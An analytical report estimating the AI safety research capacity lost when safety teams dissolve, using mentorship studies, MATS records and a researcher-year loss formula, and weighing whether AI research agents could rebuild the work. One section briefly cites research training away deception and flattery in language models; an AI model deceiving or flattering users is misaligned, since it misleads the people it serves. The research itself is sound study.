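The Nazi dismissals that Waldinger used to compare lost scientists with lost buildings also deprived students of their teachers. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger traced 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. In 1933 and 1934 the government removed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors, the University of Berlin lost 5 of its 13, and 15 of the 33 departments lost none.

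Waldinger rated each professor by how often later researchers cited their papers from 1925 to 1932, and averaged the ratings within each department for each year. He then followed the students' careers, some of which lasted into the 1980s. The table shows how much better students did when faculty quality was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | All students | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
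| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations as a mathematician | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11 on average | +6.3 |

In Waldinger's model, an equal fall in quality does the same amount of harm. These effects are large compared with the averages, and some took decades to appear. A count of German mathematicians in 1935 would have shown the missing professors but not the students who would otherwise have become professors after them.

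A simple comparison of universities can't separate good teaching from good students. A quarter of the graduates of the ten best departments became full professors, compared with 12 percent of graduates from other departments, but the best departments also attracted the most talented people. The dismissals help separate the two because the government chose whom to dismiss by ancestry or politics, not by how well their students were doing. Waldinger used only the changes in faculty quality that the dismissals had caused. He compared students in the affected departments with students elsewhere who graduated in the same year, so policies that applied to every university, such as limits on enrolment, affected both groups. He also found that the two groups had followed similar trends before 1933 and that leaving out Jewish students did not change the results.

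Most of the professors emigrated almost immediately, so they could hardly keep advising their students informally. Universities often took years to replace them, partly because the German states did not want to pay both a successor's salary and the old professor's pension. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), students of highly cited professors suffered most, and the harm did not come merely from having fewer professors per student. Much of the loss may therefore remain when an average supervisor replaces a very good one.

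A safety researcher who changes employer can usually go on supervising, so the harm to each trainee is probably smaller than it was in Germany. But Waldinger's data cover only students who finished their doctorates, and leave out anyone who gave up when their professor left. When a safety team dissolves, trainees who give up may be the larger part of the loss.

His companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of the local department mattered for doctoral students but not for professors, whose output depended on the quality of their co-authors. Senior members of a dissolved team already have co-authors elsewhere, but junior members usually don't, which is another reason to expect that juniors lose more.

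### Academic family trees

Some students would have become supervisors themselves, so the loss can continue into later generations. Researchers can trace this through academic family trees, which record who trained whom. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) uses the Mathematics Genealogy Project to count the students of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. The counts fitted a mixture of two groups, one averaging about ten students per mathematician and the other about half a student. Losing one supervisor from the first group could therefore reduce the number of trainees as much as losing twenty from the second.

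Malmgren and colleagues also asked whether mathematicians who train many students produce students who do the same. They compared the real records with 1,000 artificial family trees that kept everybody's graduation date and number of students but shuffled who had trained whom. When a supervisor trained ten or more students, those who graduated in the first third of the supervisor's career went on to train 29 percent more students than expected from the shuffled trees, while those from the last third trained 31 percent fewer. Students of supervisors who trained only one or two people trained 37 percent more than expected.

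Malmgren and colleagues point out that ambitious students may seek out a prolific supervisor early in that person's career, and less ambitious ones later. Weaker results among later students therefore don't necessarily mean that busy supervisors neglect them. An academic family tree shows who supervised whom and roughly when, but not whether a student would have failed without that supervisor. It also omits people who never entered the field.

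*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi) used records of tens of thousands of scientists and found that mentorship was associated with more celebrated research and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Even with that much data, the association doesn't establish that mentorship caused the success. Protégés also had the most impact when they were intellectually independent of their mentors, so even a long line of successful trainees may not continue the mentor's agenda.

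### Records of AI safety training

MATS, the training programme to which employers described a shortage of senior staff in interviews, publishes unusually detailed records. It pairs beginners, whom it calls fellows or scholars, with mentors for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research. MATS's *Autumn 2026* says fellows should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and that about 80 percent of recent fellows who applied to stay for another 6 to 12 months were accepted.

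In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, or about three scholars per mentor. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. The ratio understates how many people each mentor works with, because several mentors may share a fellow. That number also varies widely between mentors. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS scholars, so if he stopped mentoring, the loss would be far greater than the average suggests.

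By August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni, and it reported that 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. Earlier that year it had reported 80 percent for those who finished before 2025. The later figure may be lower because it includes another year's graduates, who had had less time to find a post, rather than because people left. Both figures are self-reported and appear in advertisements for the programme.

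Low response rates can make the share of alumni doing alignment work uncertain. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), an older MATS survey, reports that 78 percent of 72 respondents were doing alignment work, but only 46 percent of alumni had replied. The share for all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the others were doing such work, to 90 percent, if all of them were.

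In a later MATS survey of 123 respondents, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. Better skills add to the field's research capacity, but a reference may only move one candidate ahead of another for the same job. If so, the field loses less when the mentor is no longer there to write it.

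MATS names many of its mentors' employers, but its announcements don't state how many mentors each employer supplied. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* lists 13 mentors for a shared stream, all at Anthropic despite the title. By autumn 2026 MATS called it the Anthropic Stream. If all 13 took part in the summer programme, Anthropic supplied at least 13 percent of the programme's mentors. In that case, a change in Anthropic's policy on outside supervision could remove more training capacity than the dissolution of a small team.

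### Who went on supervising

The alignment group at New York University is the clearest example of supervision that continued. Its former leader, Sam Bowman, is one of the 13 mentors at Anthropic, and beginners can still learn from him through MATS. He is on leave from his professorship, so the university's doctoral students have probably lost most of his time.

After MIRI's Agent Foundations team left, at least one member seems to have taken on trainees. The summer programme included an agent foundations stream with a mentor named Abram, evidently Abram Demski. He offered each scholar an hour a week one-on-one and two hours in a group. It is unclear whether the rest of the team supervises anyone, or how this compares with Demski's mentoring at MIRI.

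There is less evidence about mentoring by former staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, which has closed. MATS lists a biosecurity mentor who worked there before joining Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. One mentor is very weak evidence about the institute's other staff, who may supervise university students or junior colleagues.

The same problem applies to OpenAI. Stephen McAleer and Milad Nasr both worked at the company and are now mentors based at Anthropic, but nothing in their biographies connects them with a dissolved team. None of the ten people in Fortune's list of OpenAI departures is among the 13 mentors. Leike leads a team at Anthropic, so he presumably trains people there, but a public list of outside mentors would not include that work.

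Lists of current mentors therefore show who continued but not who stopped. A mentor can also be absent only briefly. MATS (2026) recorded that three mentors' streams dropped out before or during the summer programme, including those of Nasr and Scott Emmons. It gave no reasons, but both have changed employers and are now listed as mentors at Anthropic. A questionnaire for former team members should therefore also ask how many people each supervised in the two years before the dissolution and the two years after.

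### A chain of mentors

A small calculation shows how the loss grows. Suppose a mentor trains *m* people a year and a share *s* of them stay in the field. A share *q* of those who stay start mentoring in the third year after the year of their own training, and train *m* people a year as well. If the first mentor stops completely and nobody takes over, the number of researchers not trained is:

after three years = 3*ms*

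after six years = 6*ms* + 6*q*(*ms*)²

The first part counts the mentor's own trainees, and the second counts the people those trainees would have trained. By the end of year six, trainees from year one would have mentored for three years, those from year two for two years, and those from year three for one year. The total is six years of mentoring multiplied by the number of trainees in each yearly group.

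If a mentor would have trained three people a year and 75 percent of them would have stayed in the field, as MATS reports for its alumni, the field loses 2.25 researchers a year, or 6.8 after three years. Some of those who stayed would also have become mentors. We assume 20 percent, which is a guess because no published record supports a figure. After six years, the field has then lost 13.5 of the mentor's own trainees and 6.1 of theirs, for a total of 19.6, nearly three times the three-year loss.

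| What happens after the mentor's team ends | Missing after 3 years | Missing after 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor stops, and nobody takes over | 6.8 | 19.6 |
| Mentor stops for one year, then resumes | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Mentor stops, but two in three trainees find someone as good | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Mentor stops, and every trainee finds someone as good | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, two-thirds of the second generation also find another mentor. If only 10 percent of those who stay become mentors, the six-year figure in the first row falls from 19.6 to 16.5. The number of trainees matters more. With one a year instead of three, the loss after six years is 5.2.

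Real chains are much less even. MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, an alumnus who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research and mentors for the programme, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. A founder like him can create jobs for many researchers, while most trainees never supervise anyone. The calculation also assumes that beginners will learn and find work in six years much as they do today. According to MATS Research, employers already see automation raising the standard people have to meet, which could reduce the share of trainees who stay.

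### Would the trainees have found someone else?

For winter 2024–25, MATS had far more mentors than it could use. Filan and Kidd's *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 scholars, while the programme expected to take 80. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and MATS made about 120 offers. With this many mentors and applicants, a mentor who withdraws doesn't reduce the number of people trained, because the programme can give the place to another mentor.

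The replacement may be a weaker mentor. MATS's advisers rated prospective mentors out of 10, and the programme generally accepted those who scored at least 7 and some who scored between 5 and 7. If the ratings are reliable, the next person on the list is usually weaker than the mentor who left. Waldinger's results suggest that having a weaker mentor can affect a trainee's career, although the students he studied worked on their dissertations for about three years, while MATS lasts 12 weeks.

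MATS's later interviews seem to contradict the idea of a surplus. Interviewees said a shortage of supervisors limited how many juniors organisations could take on. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of material collected in April 2026, also describes senior talent as scarce, but warns that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable.

Both can be true because a researcher may be willing to give a fellow an hour a week for three months but have no time to manage a new employee for three years. Fellowships can therefore have spare mentors while their graduates struggle to find anyone to work under. If a dissolved team mainly took short-term fellows, other mentors could probably absorb most of them. If it employed juniors and trained them to be independent researchers, the first row of the table is closer to the truth.

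The loss also depends on the mentor's subject. MATS accepted a relatively small share of the interpretability researchers who offered to mentor that winter, so a beginner in interpretability would probably have found another mentor. Demski asks applicants for both philosophical and mathematical skill, and few other researchers work on his subject, agent foundations. If he stopped mentoring, MATS could give his places to mentors in other subjects and train just as many people, but agent foundations would lose its trainees.

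## A worked estimate of the loss

The evidence so far covers separately where people went, how long they were between jobs, and how much less they produced without their old colleagues. Adding these parts of the loss together requires a common unit. The most convenient is the researcher-year, which is one researcher working full time for one year.

### The formula

Suppose a team dissolves and an investigator wants to know the loss to the field over the next *T* years. The members fall into three groups:

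- *e* people leave safety research.
- *m* people move to safety work elsewhere, after a gap of *g* years.
- *r* people remain in safety research at the old employer.

If the team had continued unchanged, everyone would have worked for the full *T* years. Instead, the people who continue work for *r*T + *m*(*T* − *g*) years between them, and they lose a share *d* of their output in that time because their old collaborations have ended. Replacements may add *h* researcher-years, but only if they would not otherwise have done safety research. The loss to the field is therefore:

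L = eT + mg + d[rT + m(T − g)] − h

The first term is the whole period for those who left the field, and the second is the time the others spent between jobs. The term in brackets is the working time to which the collaboration penalty applies. All head counts should be full-time equivalents.

### Thirty people over three years

Kokotajlo's count at OpenAI provides the head counts for an example, with 30 people working on AGI safety and 16 remaining. Everything else is an assumption. Ten of the 14 leavers continue in safety research elsewhere after three months, and four do not. All 16 who stayed at the company still do safety research. The period is three years, the collaboration penalty is 10 percent, and nobody replaces the leavers. So *e* = 4, *m* = 10, *r* = 16, *T* = 3, *g* = 0.25, *d* = 0.10 and *h* = 0:

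L = 4 × 3 + 10 × 0.25 + 0.10 × (16 × 3 + 10 × 2.75) = 12 + 2.5 + 7.55 = 22.05

The field loses about 22 of the 90 researcher-years that the group would have worked, or roughly a quarter. The employer loses 42, because it loses all the work of the 14 researchers who left. If the 16 who stayed also produce 10 percent less, the employer's loss rises to about 47.

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of the research capacity lost through OpenAI's dissolutions, because they did not cause all 14 departures. It also assumes that everyone would otherwise have stayed in safety research for three years. If three of the 30 would have left the field anyway, on average halfway through the period, then the dissolution did not cause 4.5 researcher-years of the loss, which leaves about 18 that it did.

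### How much each assumption matters

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Researcher-years lost to the field |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Collaboration penalty of 5 percent | 18 |
| Collaboration penalty of 15 percent | 26 |
| Collaboration penalty of 26 percent | 34 |
| Gap of six months | 24 |
| All 14 leavers continue elsewhere | 12 |
| Only 4 of the 14 continue elsewhere | 37 |
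| 4 of the 16 who stayed stop doing safety research | 33 |

The loss depends more on where people go than on the collaboration penalty. Each departing researcher who gives up safety research instead of continuing it elsewhere adds about 2.5 researcher-years to the loss. To add that much, the penalty would have to rise by more than three percentage points for everyone still working.

This conclusion would be weaker if the penalty were at the high end of the evidence. Baghai and colleagues used two statistical methods to estimate the penalty for inventors after a bankruptcy, and got 6 and 26 percent. At 26 percent, the penalty accounts for more than half of the loss. But both estimates come from comparing inventors who always worked with colleagues at the firm with inventors who never did, so they are probably too high for a group in which some people work alone. The penalty should also be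 smaller for people who leave and end up working together, as several from OpenAI did at Anthropic.

The evidence on where people went is no better. In the trial with ten people who had left OpenAI, the share still in safety research was between 40 and 100 percent. Applying that range to the 14 leavers gives a loss of 12 to 32 researcher-years. A few emails to former staff would therefore improve the estimate more than another study of inventors would.

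Each person who stays at the company but moves to product work adds 2.7 researcher-years to the loss. This is slightly more than for someone who leaves and gives up safety research, because the person who stays could have continued that research without a gap between jobs. OpenAI reassigned seven people from Mission Alignment. If all seven had been full-time safety researchers, which is doubtful, the loss over three years would be about 2 researcher-years if they all continued safety research and 21 if none did.

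Replacements can raise or lower the loss. Suppose the employer hires three people who would otherwise have built products, and they start after six months. They add 7.5 researcher-years, which reduces the field's loss from 22 to about 15. If they would otherwise have done safety research at another organisation, they add nothing. And if four of the ten leavers took posts from equally good candidates who then left the field, the field also loses the 11 researcher-years those candidates would have worked, so *h* is negative and the loss rises to 33. Setting *h* to zero is an assumption, because nobody seems to have collected data on which case is more common.

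### The same event counted for one agenda

The formula also works for a research agenda if *m* and *r* include only the people who keep working on that agenda. Everyone else counts toward *e*, even if they do safety research on another subject.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all 30 people had worked on the same agenda. Eight of the 16 who stayed continue with it, and so do three of the ten who moved. The other 19 have stopped:

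L = 19 × 3 + 3 × 0.25 + 0.10 × (8 × 3 + 3 × 2.75) = 57 + 0.75 + 3.2 = 61

The agenda loses about 61 of its 90 researcher-years, nearly three times the loss to the field. The meaning of *h* also changes, because a researcher elsewhere who gives up another safety project to continue the agenda adds to the agenda's capacity but not to the field's. An agenda can therefore recover completely while the field stays smaller than it would have been.

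### What could be added, and what resists a number

The formula counts all researchers equally, but weights could correct this. If one of the four people who leave the field did three times as much valuable work as an average member, that person counts as three, and the loss rises from 22 to 28. The right weight is hard to find, because paper counts favour people who publish, and former colleagues, who would probably judge better, may not want to rate their friends.

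The estimate could also include a percentage reduction in output for people who lose access to unreleased models and computing power. If the ten people who moved get 20 percent less done because their new employers have less of both, the loss rises to about 27. The reduction may be close to zero for somebody who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, and could be much larger for somebody who becomes an independent researcher. Somebody whose old team was short of computing power, as Leike said Superalignment was, could even get more done after moving. These percentages are guesses, because nobody has measured how much access adds to a safety researcher's output.

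The loss from unpublished results is the time others spend rediscovering them. If a team leaves 12 failed experiments unreported, and other researchers spend two months repeating each of six of them, the field loses one more researcher-year. That is small compared with 22 researcher-years, although one important result could matter more than all the others.

It is better to list trainees on a separate line. The calculation for a chain of mentors gives a number of missing people, many of whom would have started their careers after the three years ended. Adding beginners to a total for experienced researchers would also make the result hard to interpret.

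A team's influence on its employer's decisions is hard to quantify. A safety team that persuades its company to delay one dangerous release may do more good than it does in years of research, and there is no sensible way to convert one into the other. It can even be unclear whether safety researchers' influence rose or fell after a team dissolved. After dissolving Superalignment, OpenAI set up a committee to advise on its main safety and security decisions, and three months later it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. Kokotajlo nevertheless told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". The best an investigator can do is list the decisions the team had a say in and find out who has that say now.

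The result also measures the amount of research, not its importance. Goldman notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun think the dangers of advanced AI are overhyped. They could accept the estimate of 22 researcher-years and still conclude that the world had lost little.

### Whether AI agents make lost work cheaper to rebuild

AI research agents can now plan experiments, write the code and run it with little supervision. If they can redo a dissolved team's work, a loss of 22 researcher-years may be easy to make up.

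The best evidence for this is Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. On all ten problems, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

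Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human proposal on all seven, after about six hours on average. A full run costs about $960 (roughly $4 an hour for each agent) plus training hardware, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The agents also needed a score, which existed only because people had already decided which behaviours were worth preventing and built tests for them. That work is a large part of what a safety team does.

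Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model problems that had no score. They took the central questions from two papers that were not yet public and gave agents six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble its training data. The researchers who had written the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

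The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, which included repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent settled on an approach after five hours, though it had planned about 42 hours of exploration. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims instead of trying another approach. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

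Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, although that model used up its budget in just over two days. Chen and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why their agents did so much better. The more likely explanation is that agents do well when they can track their progress with a score, and badly when they have to judge it themselves.

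Newer models do not seem to have closed the gap. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to read recent papers, propose small follow-up experiments and rank them. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new, so the models had plenty of worthwhile ideas. The experiments that the models ranked first were better than a random pick, but there was no evidence that they were better than the ones the models had written down first. The AI judges may share the weaknesses of the models they judged.

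A test with human judges suggests the same for safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of research proposals and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced safety researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time.

#### Reconstructing a team's decisions from documents

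A funder who wants to revive a dead agenda would have to give the agents whatever the old team left in writing. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, using 152 outstanding papers from a machine-learning conference. They gave an agent a broad topic and the earlier research each paper had drawn on, then checked how much of the paper's idea it could reconstruct. In separate tests, they gave the agent the idea and had it design the experiments, or gave it the findings and had it write the paper.

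On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.29 for its best idea, 0.36 for the experiments and 0.65 for the write-up. It often recovered the general problem but rarely the reasoning behind the chosen method. It did worst at reconstructing the ideas for new benchmarks, scoring 0.18, and agents like Anthropic's need benchmarks before they can start. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) likewise finds that people are still pivotal when agents create benchmarks, especially in coming up with the ideas.

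These scores may understate what current agents can do. Si and colleagues mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an old model, because a newer one might have been trained on the papers. An agent can also replace the original idea with a better one, but a different idea is of limited use to somebody trying to continue a particular agenda.

Agents therefore make some parts of a team's work much easier to rebuild, including code, repeated experiments and improvements that an existing test can measure. Agents are much less able to replace the people who chose the problems, built the tests and noticed when an approach was failing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, because many of its tasks are hard to check. If this is right, a dissolved team may also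 have included some of the few people who could have caught such errors.

#### The old team would have had agents too

Cheap agents can increase the loss, because the team would have used them too. If agents double every researcher's output, the 22 lost researcher-years would have produced twice as much research. The loss shrinks only if agents need so few people to do the work that computing power, rather than the number of researchers, limits progress.

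This may already be nearly true for problems with a clear score, but it isn't for the rest. Wen and colleagues, who built Anthropic's earlier agents, say they have far more promising research directions than people to work on them, and they hope agents will free researchers for vaguer and riskier problems. In the formula, agents' work belongs in *h* only if nobody would have run those agents had the team survived. For example, *h* would include the work if a company gave its old safety team's computing budget to agents working on the same problems, but not if a group would have run the agents anyway.

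### The minimum record

Most of the uncertainty in the worked example comes from facts that somebody knew at the time and nobody wrote down. A short record would be enough to replace most of the assumptions:

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the team a year before the first departures, with the share of their time spent on safety | The size of the team |
| Each person's employer, subject and share of time on safety after 6, 12, 24 and 36 months | *e*, *m* and *r*, for the field and for the agenda |
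| The dates on which each person stopped and resumed research | *g* |
| Each person's main collaborators before and after | A better guess at *d* |
| Each replacement's starting date and what they would otherwise have done | *h* |
| Open problems, the reasons for pursuing them, and why the team dropped any | Orphaned agendas |
| Failed and unfinished experiments | Unpublished results |
| Who supervised whom | Trainees |

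The two rows about research problems and experiments would also help whoever continues the work. Si and colleagues found that their agents' ideas came closer to the original paper each time the topic description became more specific. A note that states the exact question and why it was asked should therefore be much more useful than a heading such as "interpretability". Chen and colleagues found that their agents closed 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score on flattery with a prepared survey of earlier research, and about 21 percent without one. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference is only suggestive.

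A team that works with agents can keep a record of its experiments with almost no extra effort. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish only what worked, while agents log every failure by default. Their agents also did better when they could browse one another's complete findings than when they had to search by keyword, which is a reason to preserve whole logs and not just summaries. But the employer normally owns the logs, so other researchers can use them after a dissolution only if the employer releases them.

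An employer can fill in most of the table from its own files, but would have to ask former staff where they went. Publishing yearly totals for each team, without names, would be enough to let outsiders check a claim that reassigned staff still do similar work. With each annual report, a funder could require a roster, a list of open problems, and the members' consent to a follow-up if the team ends. The funder is also best placed to ask new grantees what they would have done without the grant, which is the hardest part of *h* to learn afterwards.

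Outside observers will rarely trace everyone, so they should calculate the loss twice, as with the continuation rate. Suppose they find six of the example's 14 leavers in safety research and two outside it, but cannot trace the other six. With the other assumptions unchanged, the field loses 17 researcher-years if all six continued in safety research and 32 if none did.
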